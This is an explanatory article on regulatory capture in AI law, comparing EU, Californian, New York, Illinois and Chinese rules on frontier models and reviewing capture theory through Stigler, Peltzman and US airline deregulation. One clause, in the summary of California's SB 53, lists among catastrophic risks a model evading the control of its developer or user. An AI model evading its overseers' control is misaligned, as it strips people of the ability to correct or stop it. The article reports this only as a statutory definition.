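# Regulatory capture and zero-sum politics in AI regulation

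## What AI rules require, and the dispute over whom they serve

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on the people who make or enforce the rules leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying older industries. It has been a common accusation in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2023, because governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build the largest AI models, and those companies have taken a large part in the discussion.

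Critics make two opposing charges of regulatory capture. Some say that strict rules suit the biggest AI companies, which can afford to comply while smaller competitors cannot. Others say that the companies have used their influence to keep the rules weak or to prevent them altogether. Supporters reply that the rules protect the public from real dangers. The same rule could protect both the public and the companies that already lead the market. For example, a safety test can prevent accidents and also cost more than a new company can pay.

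Politicians make these claims too. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the state's law, the first in the US on the most capable models, as good for both innovation and public safety. People blame capture both for regulation and for the lack of it. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

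### Capture, rents and the public interest

A few terms recur throughout the subject. An incumbent is a company already established in a market, as Google is in web search. An entrant is a company that is trying to get into a market or has just done so, such as a start-up about to release its first chatbot. A rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, here because a rule limits competition. Where a city caps the number of taxi licences, for instance, the owners can charge more than they could if anyone were free to drive, and the extra is a rent. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss, as when two companies compete for a single government contract of fixed value. (Safety rules mostly aren't like that. An accident that doesn't happen is a gain with no equal loss on the other side, though people can still fight over who pays for preventing it.)

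Capture itself can run either way. If established airlines persuade a regulator to refuse a licence to a cheaper and equally safe rival, that is capture, and it is also capture if they persuade the regulator to drop an inspection that passengers need. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define the term broadly enough to include both, and they note that most commentators on AI have only the first kind in mind. Their definition has two parts, a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it, and both have to be there. A bad policy that no company had a hand in is just a mistake. A company that talks a government into a good policy has captured nobody. (How anyone could prove the link between influence and outcome is a harder matter, and the theory of capture has a good deal to offer on it.)

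The public interest is what benefits the population as a whole, including people who neither own the industry nor buy from it. It is much harder to identify in AI than in clean drinking water. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups about what regulation of general-purpose AI ought to achieve. The interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, beneficial use in seven and innovation in only three. These counts are a poor guide to how common each view is, because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops such models. The range of goals matters more, because two people can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it is capture if one sees a delayed product launch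 as a harm and the other sees it as the law's purpose.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. When describing what capture would look like, most worried about rules that were too weak or about having no rules. The interviews took place before any of the US laws described below existed, so they don't assess those laws. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those from companies that would benefit if people believed them.

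It helps, then, to separate three outcomes:

- A rule may protect the public, by preventing some harm that would otherwise have happened, at a price worth paying.
- A rule may shut out rivals, by creating a barrier to entry: a cost or legal requirement that entrants must meet and that makes it harder for them to compete with incumbents.
- A rule may be so weak that it protects nobody, because companies can comply by carrying on as before.

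A rule that shuts out rivals may still prevent accidents, and a rule that only requires tedious paperwork could shut out rivals without protecting anyone. The text of a law establishes who has to comply, whether a company could comply without changing anything, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Evidence is needed to determine what compliance costs and whether it makes anyone safer. The rest of this section covers the texts.

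### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It has been coming into force in stages since August 2024. It has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks.

The Act sorts general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to a statement by the European Commission, the EU's executive, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright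 law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model belongs to the class with the heaviest duties.

That class begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model above this line poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm on the scale of the whole EU market. Its provider must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The expensive safety work therefore falls on companies that train very large models, while a company well behind the leaders has to write some documents.

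These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The evaluations can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. These powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. None of the American laws gives a regulator comparable powers.

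The rules on uses are further behind. Providers of systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

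As of December 2026, a company that trains a large model has enforceable duties, while a company that sells software for screening job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act's transparency duties, which cover matters such as marking AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. The amendment was also not a general retreat, since it added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have been in force since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on uses, while the AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

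### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but as of December 2026 only California's is in effect. That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrowed most of their wording from it. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois law start a year later.

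All three use the same two thresholds. The California law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature explains in the law's opening findings that it aims to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

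A large frontier developer in California has to:

- publish a "frontier AI framework", which is a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models against theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company;
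- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes biased hiring software, lost jobs and copyright. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a reportable incident only if it has led to death or injury,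 or if it falls under another heading.

SB 53 has each company write its own safety standard, which is the law's most important feature for judging whom it serves. The law lists the topics a safety framework must cover, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk or specify a test that models must pass, and it leaves the decision to release with the developer. The state can punish a company only for failing to publish required documents, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to do what it promised. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

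Someone who worries about weak rules could object that the law only requires what companies were already doing. A supporter could reply that it turns a promise a company could quietly drop into one it must keep or publicly revise, with reasons, within 30 days. Both readings seem right but incomplete, and which matters more depends on whether a company ever wants to break its promise. The text gives little support to the worry that the law shuts out rivals. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a short report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses and the like), report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and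 only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced a computation-based definition of "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

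The remaining provisions are close to SB 53, with some additions in the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large frontier developers will split the cost. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a disclosure statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and they must renew it at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This registration is far less strict than pre-market approval, in which a regulator has to agree before a product goes on sale. The office may also write further rules on reporting, so the law could become heavier, or at least more detailed, without another vote.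 Universities in the state are exempt for academic research. So are companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois went a step further by requiring outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary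 and a redacted copy. Registration and 72-hour incident reporting start in 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day registration is late. The fines match New York's.

The audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework without anyone noticing. It does less to fix an undemanding framework, because the auditor checks compliance and internal controls, and the law doesn't require a judgement on whether the company's standard was high enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

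These thresholds may not pick out the right companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training computation is a poor proxy for danger and is becoming a worse one. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many larger models at coding because it had been trained to reason at length before answering, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also note that it is unclear whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data, or whether a training run that failed and had to restart should count twice. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

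SB 53 addresses some of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in its computing total, which matters more than it used to. Its definition does not mention artificial data or failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. They estimate that five to ten firms produce frontier systems in the United States. The states' revenue test partly matches their idea because it measures the company, but it applies only after the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and the framework needs to cover only models above that line. Under this test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales would escape the main duties, while a small laboratory owned by a large corporation would not, because the law counts the revenue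 of affiliates.

### United States federal law

Congress has passed no equivalent of these state laws, so no federal statute requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a safety framework, report incidents or submit to an audit. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he justified California's role by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. General federal law still applies to AI, and some harmful uses, such as identity fraud, were crimes before anyone used AI for them.

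The White House has instead tried to restrain the states. An executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act despite the order, and Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026 over the Trump administration's strong opposition, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies but does not repeal state statutes, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them (pre-emption).

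The states have left room for a federal standard. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and in all three states a developer can meet the duty to report incidents by complying with a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least as strict. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole law, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits. The three laws are similar enough to provide some of the uniformity of a national law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an emerging common model, whereas Skadden sees a growing patchwork. How much extra legal work the differences create for a company depends on details such as whether it must report an incident within 15 days or 72 hours.

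### China

China regulates AI services offered to the public, and pays little attention to the size of the model or the company behind it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public.

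Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, label generated images and video, and act against illegal content. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that would undermine state power, so the public interest, as these rules define it, includes political control, a goal that critics of the American and European laws would reject. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots, and providers have had to complete the filing before launch. That puts China closer to pre-market approval than the EU or any American state, and small companies are not exempt. The Measures set no fines of their own but refer to the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity,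 data security and personal information. Where those laws don't provide a penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Thresholds, duties and fines side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 operations and able to generate language | Technical documents, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
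| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers of systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | Risk management, records, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside products |
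| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus registration and incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | From 1 January 2027 |
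| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus an annual independent audit | Same as New York | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services open to the public, of any size | Lawful data, content controls, labels; security assessment and filing for services that can influence opinion | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | In force since 15 August 2023 |

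The penalties differ even more than the table suggests, because the European one grows with the company's revenue and the American ones are fixed. The EU's 3% exceeds its €15 million figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, while California's $1 million is 0.005% of revenue and New York's original $10 million would have been 0.05%. Fines can add up over several violations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general can hurt a company in ways beyond the fine, but it's hard to believe that a company of that size would change a major decision to avoid the fine alone. A fixed fine also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest company it covers. At $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%, forty times the share for the $20 billion company.

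## How an industry can gain from being regulated

A company can gain from regulation, despite the cost of fines, audits and reports, if the rules let it charge more or keep competitors away, and the extra income exceeds what it spends on complying. Economists developed this theory mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly by studying agencies that set prices and decided who could do business. The European and American AI laws do neither, so only part of the theory applies to them.

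### Why small groups organise better than large ones

The starting point is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson. People who share an interest don't automatically act on it, because each of them benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding.

Free-riding is a much bigger problem for large groups than for small ones. Suppose a rule would let four equal companies collect an extra $100 million a year from 50 million customers, and a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $1 million. Each company would gain $25 million a year, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign alone. Each customer would lose $2 a year, which is too little to justify an evening of reading about the rule, let alone funding a campaign against it, even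 though the customers together would lose at least as much as the companies gain.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that their associations sell members something besides lobbying, such as a journal or insurance, and pay for the lobbying out of the proceeds. People also join campaigns because they think the cause is right, which a calculation of personal gain leaves out.

### What an industry wants from the state

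Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, turned this into a theory of where regulation comes from. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something that political parties sell and industries buy, paying with votes and with resources such as campaign contributions. As a rule, he argued, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things that an industry may want:

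- money, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies that US airlines had received by 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail;
- control over the entry of new rivals;
- power over substitutes and complements (butter producers would like the state to hold back margarine and encourage bread);
- fixed prices, with an agency that can punish anyone who undercuts them.

Cash subsidies may be the simplest benefit a government can give an industry, but they attract new firms that want a share. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American. He thought the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the treasury, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. The extra profit from a government benefit lasts only if something keeps new firms out. Stigler therefore proposed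 that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

In his account, politicians go along with this because refusing is dangerous. A representative who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, while the voters who each save a few dollars hardly notice.

The theory allows for small firms to win too. They have votes and sympathetic representatives, so they often do better in politics than their market share would suggest, as Coglianese also notes in *Stigler, The Economic Theory of Economic Regulation*. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. The revenue thresholds in the American AI laws, which spare smaller developers, are about as consistent with this pattern as with a concern for fair competition.

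Stigler tested the theory twice, first on the weight limits that every state had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. He predicted that a state would allow heavier trucks if its farmers owned many of them, if its railroads mostly carried goods over long distances (where trucks were weaker competitors), and if it had good roads. A regression, which estimates how closely each factor is related to the outcome, supported all three predictions. Some rules blatantly protected the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

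This is decent evidence that the railroads had influence, but weaker evidence for the general theory, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also have considered the state of the roads and the needs of farmers. A competing industry had also imposed these rules on the truckers, who hadn't acquired them for themselves.

The second test was about occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise without a licence. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it employed a larger share of the workforce and if more of its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. All nine statistically significant results matched his predictions, but more than half of his estimates were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, living in cities mattered but the size of the occupation barely did. His data were also poor. For example,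 he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were licensing them by 1910. Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of additional support from a comparison between occupations, and ProMarket describes his statistics as basic, with no checks on whether the results would hold under different assumptions.

The theory owed much of its appeal to studies of other industries, which found that regulation did nearly the opposite of what it was supposed to do. Martin Neil Baily (1989) recounts in *Summary of the Papers* that regulation raised prices in industries with many competing companies, such as trucking, and failed to hold prices down in monopolies such as public utilities.

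### A price between competition and monopoly

If industries simply bought their rules, it is hard to see why regulators made American railroads keep running passenger trains that the companies wanted to drop. The legal scholar Richard Posner raised this objection early on. Sam Peltzman, an economist who worked in the same tradition as Stigler, answered it in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by supposing that a regulator balances several groups. The regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise

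M(p, π)

where M is political support (votes, and money that helps to win votes), p is the price that customers pay and π is the industry's profit above a normal return. Support falls when the price rises, because customers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. The regulator can't choose the two separately, since profit depends on price: π = f(p). Profit grows as the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Beyond that, the industry loses so many sales that a further increase would reduce its profit.

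The best price for the regulator is the one at which a small increase would win exactly as much support from the industry as it would lose from customers. In symbols,

M<sub>π</sub> × f′(p) = −M<sub>p</sub>

Here M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from one more dollar of profit, f′(p) is the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, and −M<sub>p</sub> is the support that customers withdraw in response to that increase. At the monopoly price, f′(p) is zero, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every customer. A regulator who cares at all about customers will therefore set the price below the monopoly level. At the competitive price, a small increase gives the industry its first rents, and if the industry is well organised, the support it offers in return outweighs the support customers withdraw. The regulated price therefore ends up between the competitive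 and monopoly prices.

In an invented example, each unit of a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 minus p units when the price is p dollars. The regulator gains one point of support for each dollar of profit and loses 40 points for each dollar the price is above $20.

| Price | Industry profit | Political support |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | $0 | 0 |
| $30 | $700 | 300 |
| $40 | $1,200 | 400 |
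| $50 | $1,500 | 300 |
| $60 (monopoly) | $1,600 | 0 |

The regulator sets the price at $40, which gives the industry three-quarters of the monopoly profit. If customers had no political weight, the price would be $60, the extreme case of Stigler's theory. If they had twice the weight, the price would be $20, and the regulator would have served the public while acting only in its own interest.

The unwanted passenger trains can now be explained as part of an exchange in which regulators protected the railroads from competition and the railroads gave up some of the proceeds to serve travellers whose votes mattered. Gary Becker, another economist of the same school, added that such favours have a limit. As the price rises, customers lose more than producers gain, because some sales no longer happen, and the growing loss eventually provokes resistance.

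Peltzman's version fits the facts better than Stigler's, partly because it is harder to contradict. Almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels is consistent with some set of political weights, so the model predicts little unless someone can measure the weights beforehand.

The theory also needs some adaptation for safety laws, where the regulator chooses a level of strictness instead of a price. Stricter rules usually lower profits, so the same trade-off would lead to rules weaker than the public would want. It would lead to needlessly strict rules only if they hurt rivals more than the influential companies. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later accepted that the spread of "social regulation", above all environmental rules, was a problem for the original theory, though he wrote that capture seemed to fit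 trucking and licensing. Such social regulation was already spreading when Stigler published his paper.

### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to tell these cases apart in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. The AI examples below are not Wilson's.

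| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight. Example: whether AI developers must pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised opponent. Example: safety duties for frontier developers |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the organised few get a favour that hardly anyone else notices. Example: a licence that keeps new AI companies out | Majoritarian politics: nobody has a special reason to organise, and general opinion decides. Example: a duty on everyone to label AI-generated images |

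Judged by their stated purpose, the laws in California, New York and Illinois are examples of entrepreneurial politics. Their main duties fall on a handful of companies, while the benefit of preventing a disaster would be spread across the whole population. Olson's reasoning suggests that such laws would fail to pass. Wilson thought they could pass when a legislator, campaigner or journalist, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, mobilised people who would otherwise have stayed quiet, often after a scandal or an accident. The danger of capture comes later, when public attention has faded but the companies still have lawyers working on the subject.

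A safety law leads to client politics if complying with it is so expensive that smaller developers give up. The leading companies then collect a rent, which their customers pay without knowing why prices are high. It is hard to tell from a law's supporters whether this will happen, since companies that expect to profit from a rule sometimes campaign for it alongside people who want it for moral reasons.

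### The Civil Aeronautics Board

For 40 years, US airlines operated under a system that looked very much like client politics. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 and gave it power over fares and routes on flights between states. Elizabeth Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* describes how the board used that power. Bailey, an economist, joined the board in the late 1970s and helped dismantle it, so she was not a neutral observer, but much of her evidence consists of public records.

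Between 1938 and 1976, the board turned down scores of applications and certified no new trunk carriers (major airlines for the busiest routes). In the early 1970s it also refused to consider any requests for new routes, even from existing airlines. The board restricted cargo companies too. An applicant had to prove that its service would meet "public convenience and necessity", which allowed established carriers to block competition on their routes. In 1975 the board rejected Federal Express's request to fly five larger aircraft, so the company kept flying several small jets at once along its busiest routes.

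John Robson, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the mid-1970s, recalled in the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* that members spent time on matters such as whether employees of two affiliated airlines could wear similar uniforms. Staff often struggled to write plausible justifications for decisions the board had reached for other reasons.

The board had no authority over flights within a single state, which created something close to an experiment. California and Texas were both large enough to support airlines that never crossed a state border and so faced little regulation. Fares in California were about half those on routes the board regulated. In 1974, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, or 5.5 cents a mile. Airlines regulated by the board charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, or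 10.4 cents a mile. In Texas, Southwest Airlines was making money with low fares from the early 1970s.

For hearings in 1975, Senate staff checked the obvious reasons the routes might differ. The routes carried similar numbers of passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated safety, found that weather in the East added no extra costs. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of the gap, which was $20 or $30 on most routes.

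Much of the difference came from how the airlines used their aircraft. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60% of them, while American Airlines put 121 seats in the same model and filled 55%. An average flight therefore carried about 95 people on Pacific Southwest and 67 on American. The board fixed fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often, with emptier planes. Martin Baily reports Peltzman's estimates that airlines filled 63% of their seats in the 1950s and only 48% in the early 1970s. Peltzman also thought that regulation had been worth about 10% of revenue to the airlines and their employees until the late 1960s, after which the cost of the extra flights used up the gain, even though passengers were still paying high fares.

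### Why Congress abolished the controls

Under Stigler's theory, this arrangement should have lasted as long as the airlines wanted it. The major airlines and their unions did want it. Airport operators worried about their long-term leases, and small towns feared losing subsidised flights. Congress still passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act phased out control of entry and fares over the next few years and closed the board by January 1985, but it left safety regulation in place.

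*The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) examines why a wave of deregulation took place between 1975 and 1980. The wave surprised most political scientists, who had long believed in "iron triangles" of agencies, industries and members of Congress, all with a stake in keeping the rules. Derthick and Quirk accepted that industries had captured the agencies. According to McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, they argued that politicians brought it about by using hearings and oversight to expose the protectionism, with help from economists and from reformers whom presidents appointed to the agencies. Senator Edward Kennedy held the hearings on airlines, and the economist Alfred Kahn, President Carter's choice to head the Civil Aeronautics Board, began opening the market before Congress had acted. The Hoover Institution also attributes deregulation partly to luck,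 including a split among the organised defenders of regulation.

Peltzman returned to the economic theory in 1989 and tried to defend it. He argued that groups that support regulation for the rents should stop supporting it once the rents disappear. The railroads fitted this well, since regulation had become unprofitable for them by the early 1970s and they eventually asked for deregulation. He thought the airlines fitted too, because the extra flights had used up their gains. Trucking did not fit, because Congress deregulated it even though unionised truck workers were earning over 30% more than they otherwise would have and the premium was growing. For long-distance telephone calls, Peltzman preferred the old public-interest explanation, since microwave transmission had removed the technical reason for a monopoly.

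If the controls were no longer worth anything, as Peltzman's account of the airlines holds, it's strange that the companies fought so hard to keep them. They may have done so partly out of fear, since nobody could tell which airlines would survive open competition. But Roger Noll and Michael Levine, two specialists in regulation who discussed the paper when Peltzman presented it, maintained that the benefits of airline regulation were rising when it ended.

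Levine (1981) had already offered a different explanation in *Revisionism Revised?*, which called airline deregulation over the industry's opposition "flatly inconsistent with the Stigler hypothesis". He proposed that Congress had meant well in 1938. Companies were failing everywhere during the Depression, so it seemed reasonable to protect a young industry from ruinous competition, and the senator in charge of the bill denied that it would shield existing airlines from new ones. In his account, economists showed that the policy was a mistake, and Congress eventually corrected it. Levine also objected that if everyone acted for private gain in politics, hardly anyone would bother to vote.

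Levine had worked on the board's staff under Kahn, and his account makes the reformers look good. He also has to explain why the correction took 40 years. The most plausible reading combines the two accounts. Airlines with a strong interest in the rules could keep them going for decades while few people paid attention, but not after a senator had publicized the price of a ticket to Los Angeles. Bailey likewise puts passenger deregulation in Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics.

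She puts the deregulation of air cargo a year earlier under client politics, because the cargo airlines wanted the controls gone and few people organised against them. Federal Express's share price rose from $9.16 to $34.75 in two months. An industry's support for removing a rule doesn't prove that the rule served the public, and here both the companies and the public seem to have gained. Passengers gained too. An estimate Bailey cites puts 2005 fares about 30% below what the old formula would have produced, a saving of some $28 billion that year.

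### What someone has to prove

The airline board is the standard example of capture, but the evidence for it still needs checking. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars and journalists find capture far too easily. Stigler had written that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who follows this advice will almost always find a group that appears to have captured the regulator.

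One of Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's examples is a US limit on cotton dust in factories. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that the companies now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have survived because the public liked it, or because any law is hard to change. They are also unconvinced by a famous letter of 1892, in which a corporate lawyer told a railroad president that the new railroad regulator would come to see things the industry's way. The letter is a prediction by an interested party and isn't evidence of what the regulator later did.

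They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- **The public interest.** The accuser has to say what policy would serve the public, in terms specific enough for evidence or argument to prove wrong. For airlines, this might be the lowest fares consistent with safe flights.
- **A shift in policy.** The policy has to have moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted.
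- **Action and intent.** The industry has to have pushed for the shift deliberately, and hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that the industry benefited.

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, but even there they find proof of the third element "elusive". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and says that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may cause people to miss real capture. Companies don't usually write down that they intend to harm the public, and many sincerely believe that their interests match the public's. So failing to prove capture doesn't show that a regulator is independent.

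A strict test for capture is useful, though. In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter describe a new study of the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Scholars had long treated the refusal as a favour to existing stations. The study found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure, and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

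Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong by subtracting a rule's ordinary costs (K) and the damage that industry influence does to it (C) from its benefits (B). Capture is weak if B − K − C is still positive, so that the public is better off with the distorted rule than with none, and strong if the result is negative. (Their full version allows for a cutoff other than zero.) For example, if a rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million, and influence does $15 million of damage, the rule is still worth $25 million and the sensible response is to repair it. If the damage is $50 million instead, the public loses $10 million by keeping the rule.

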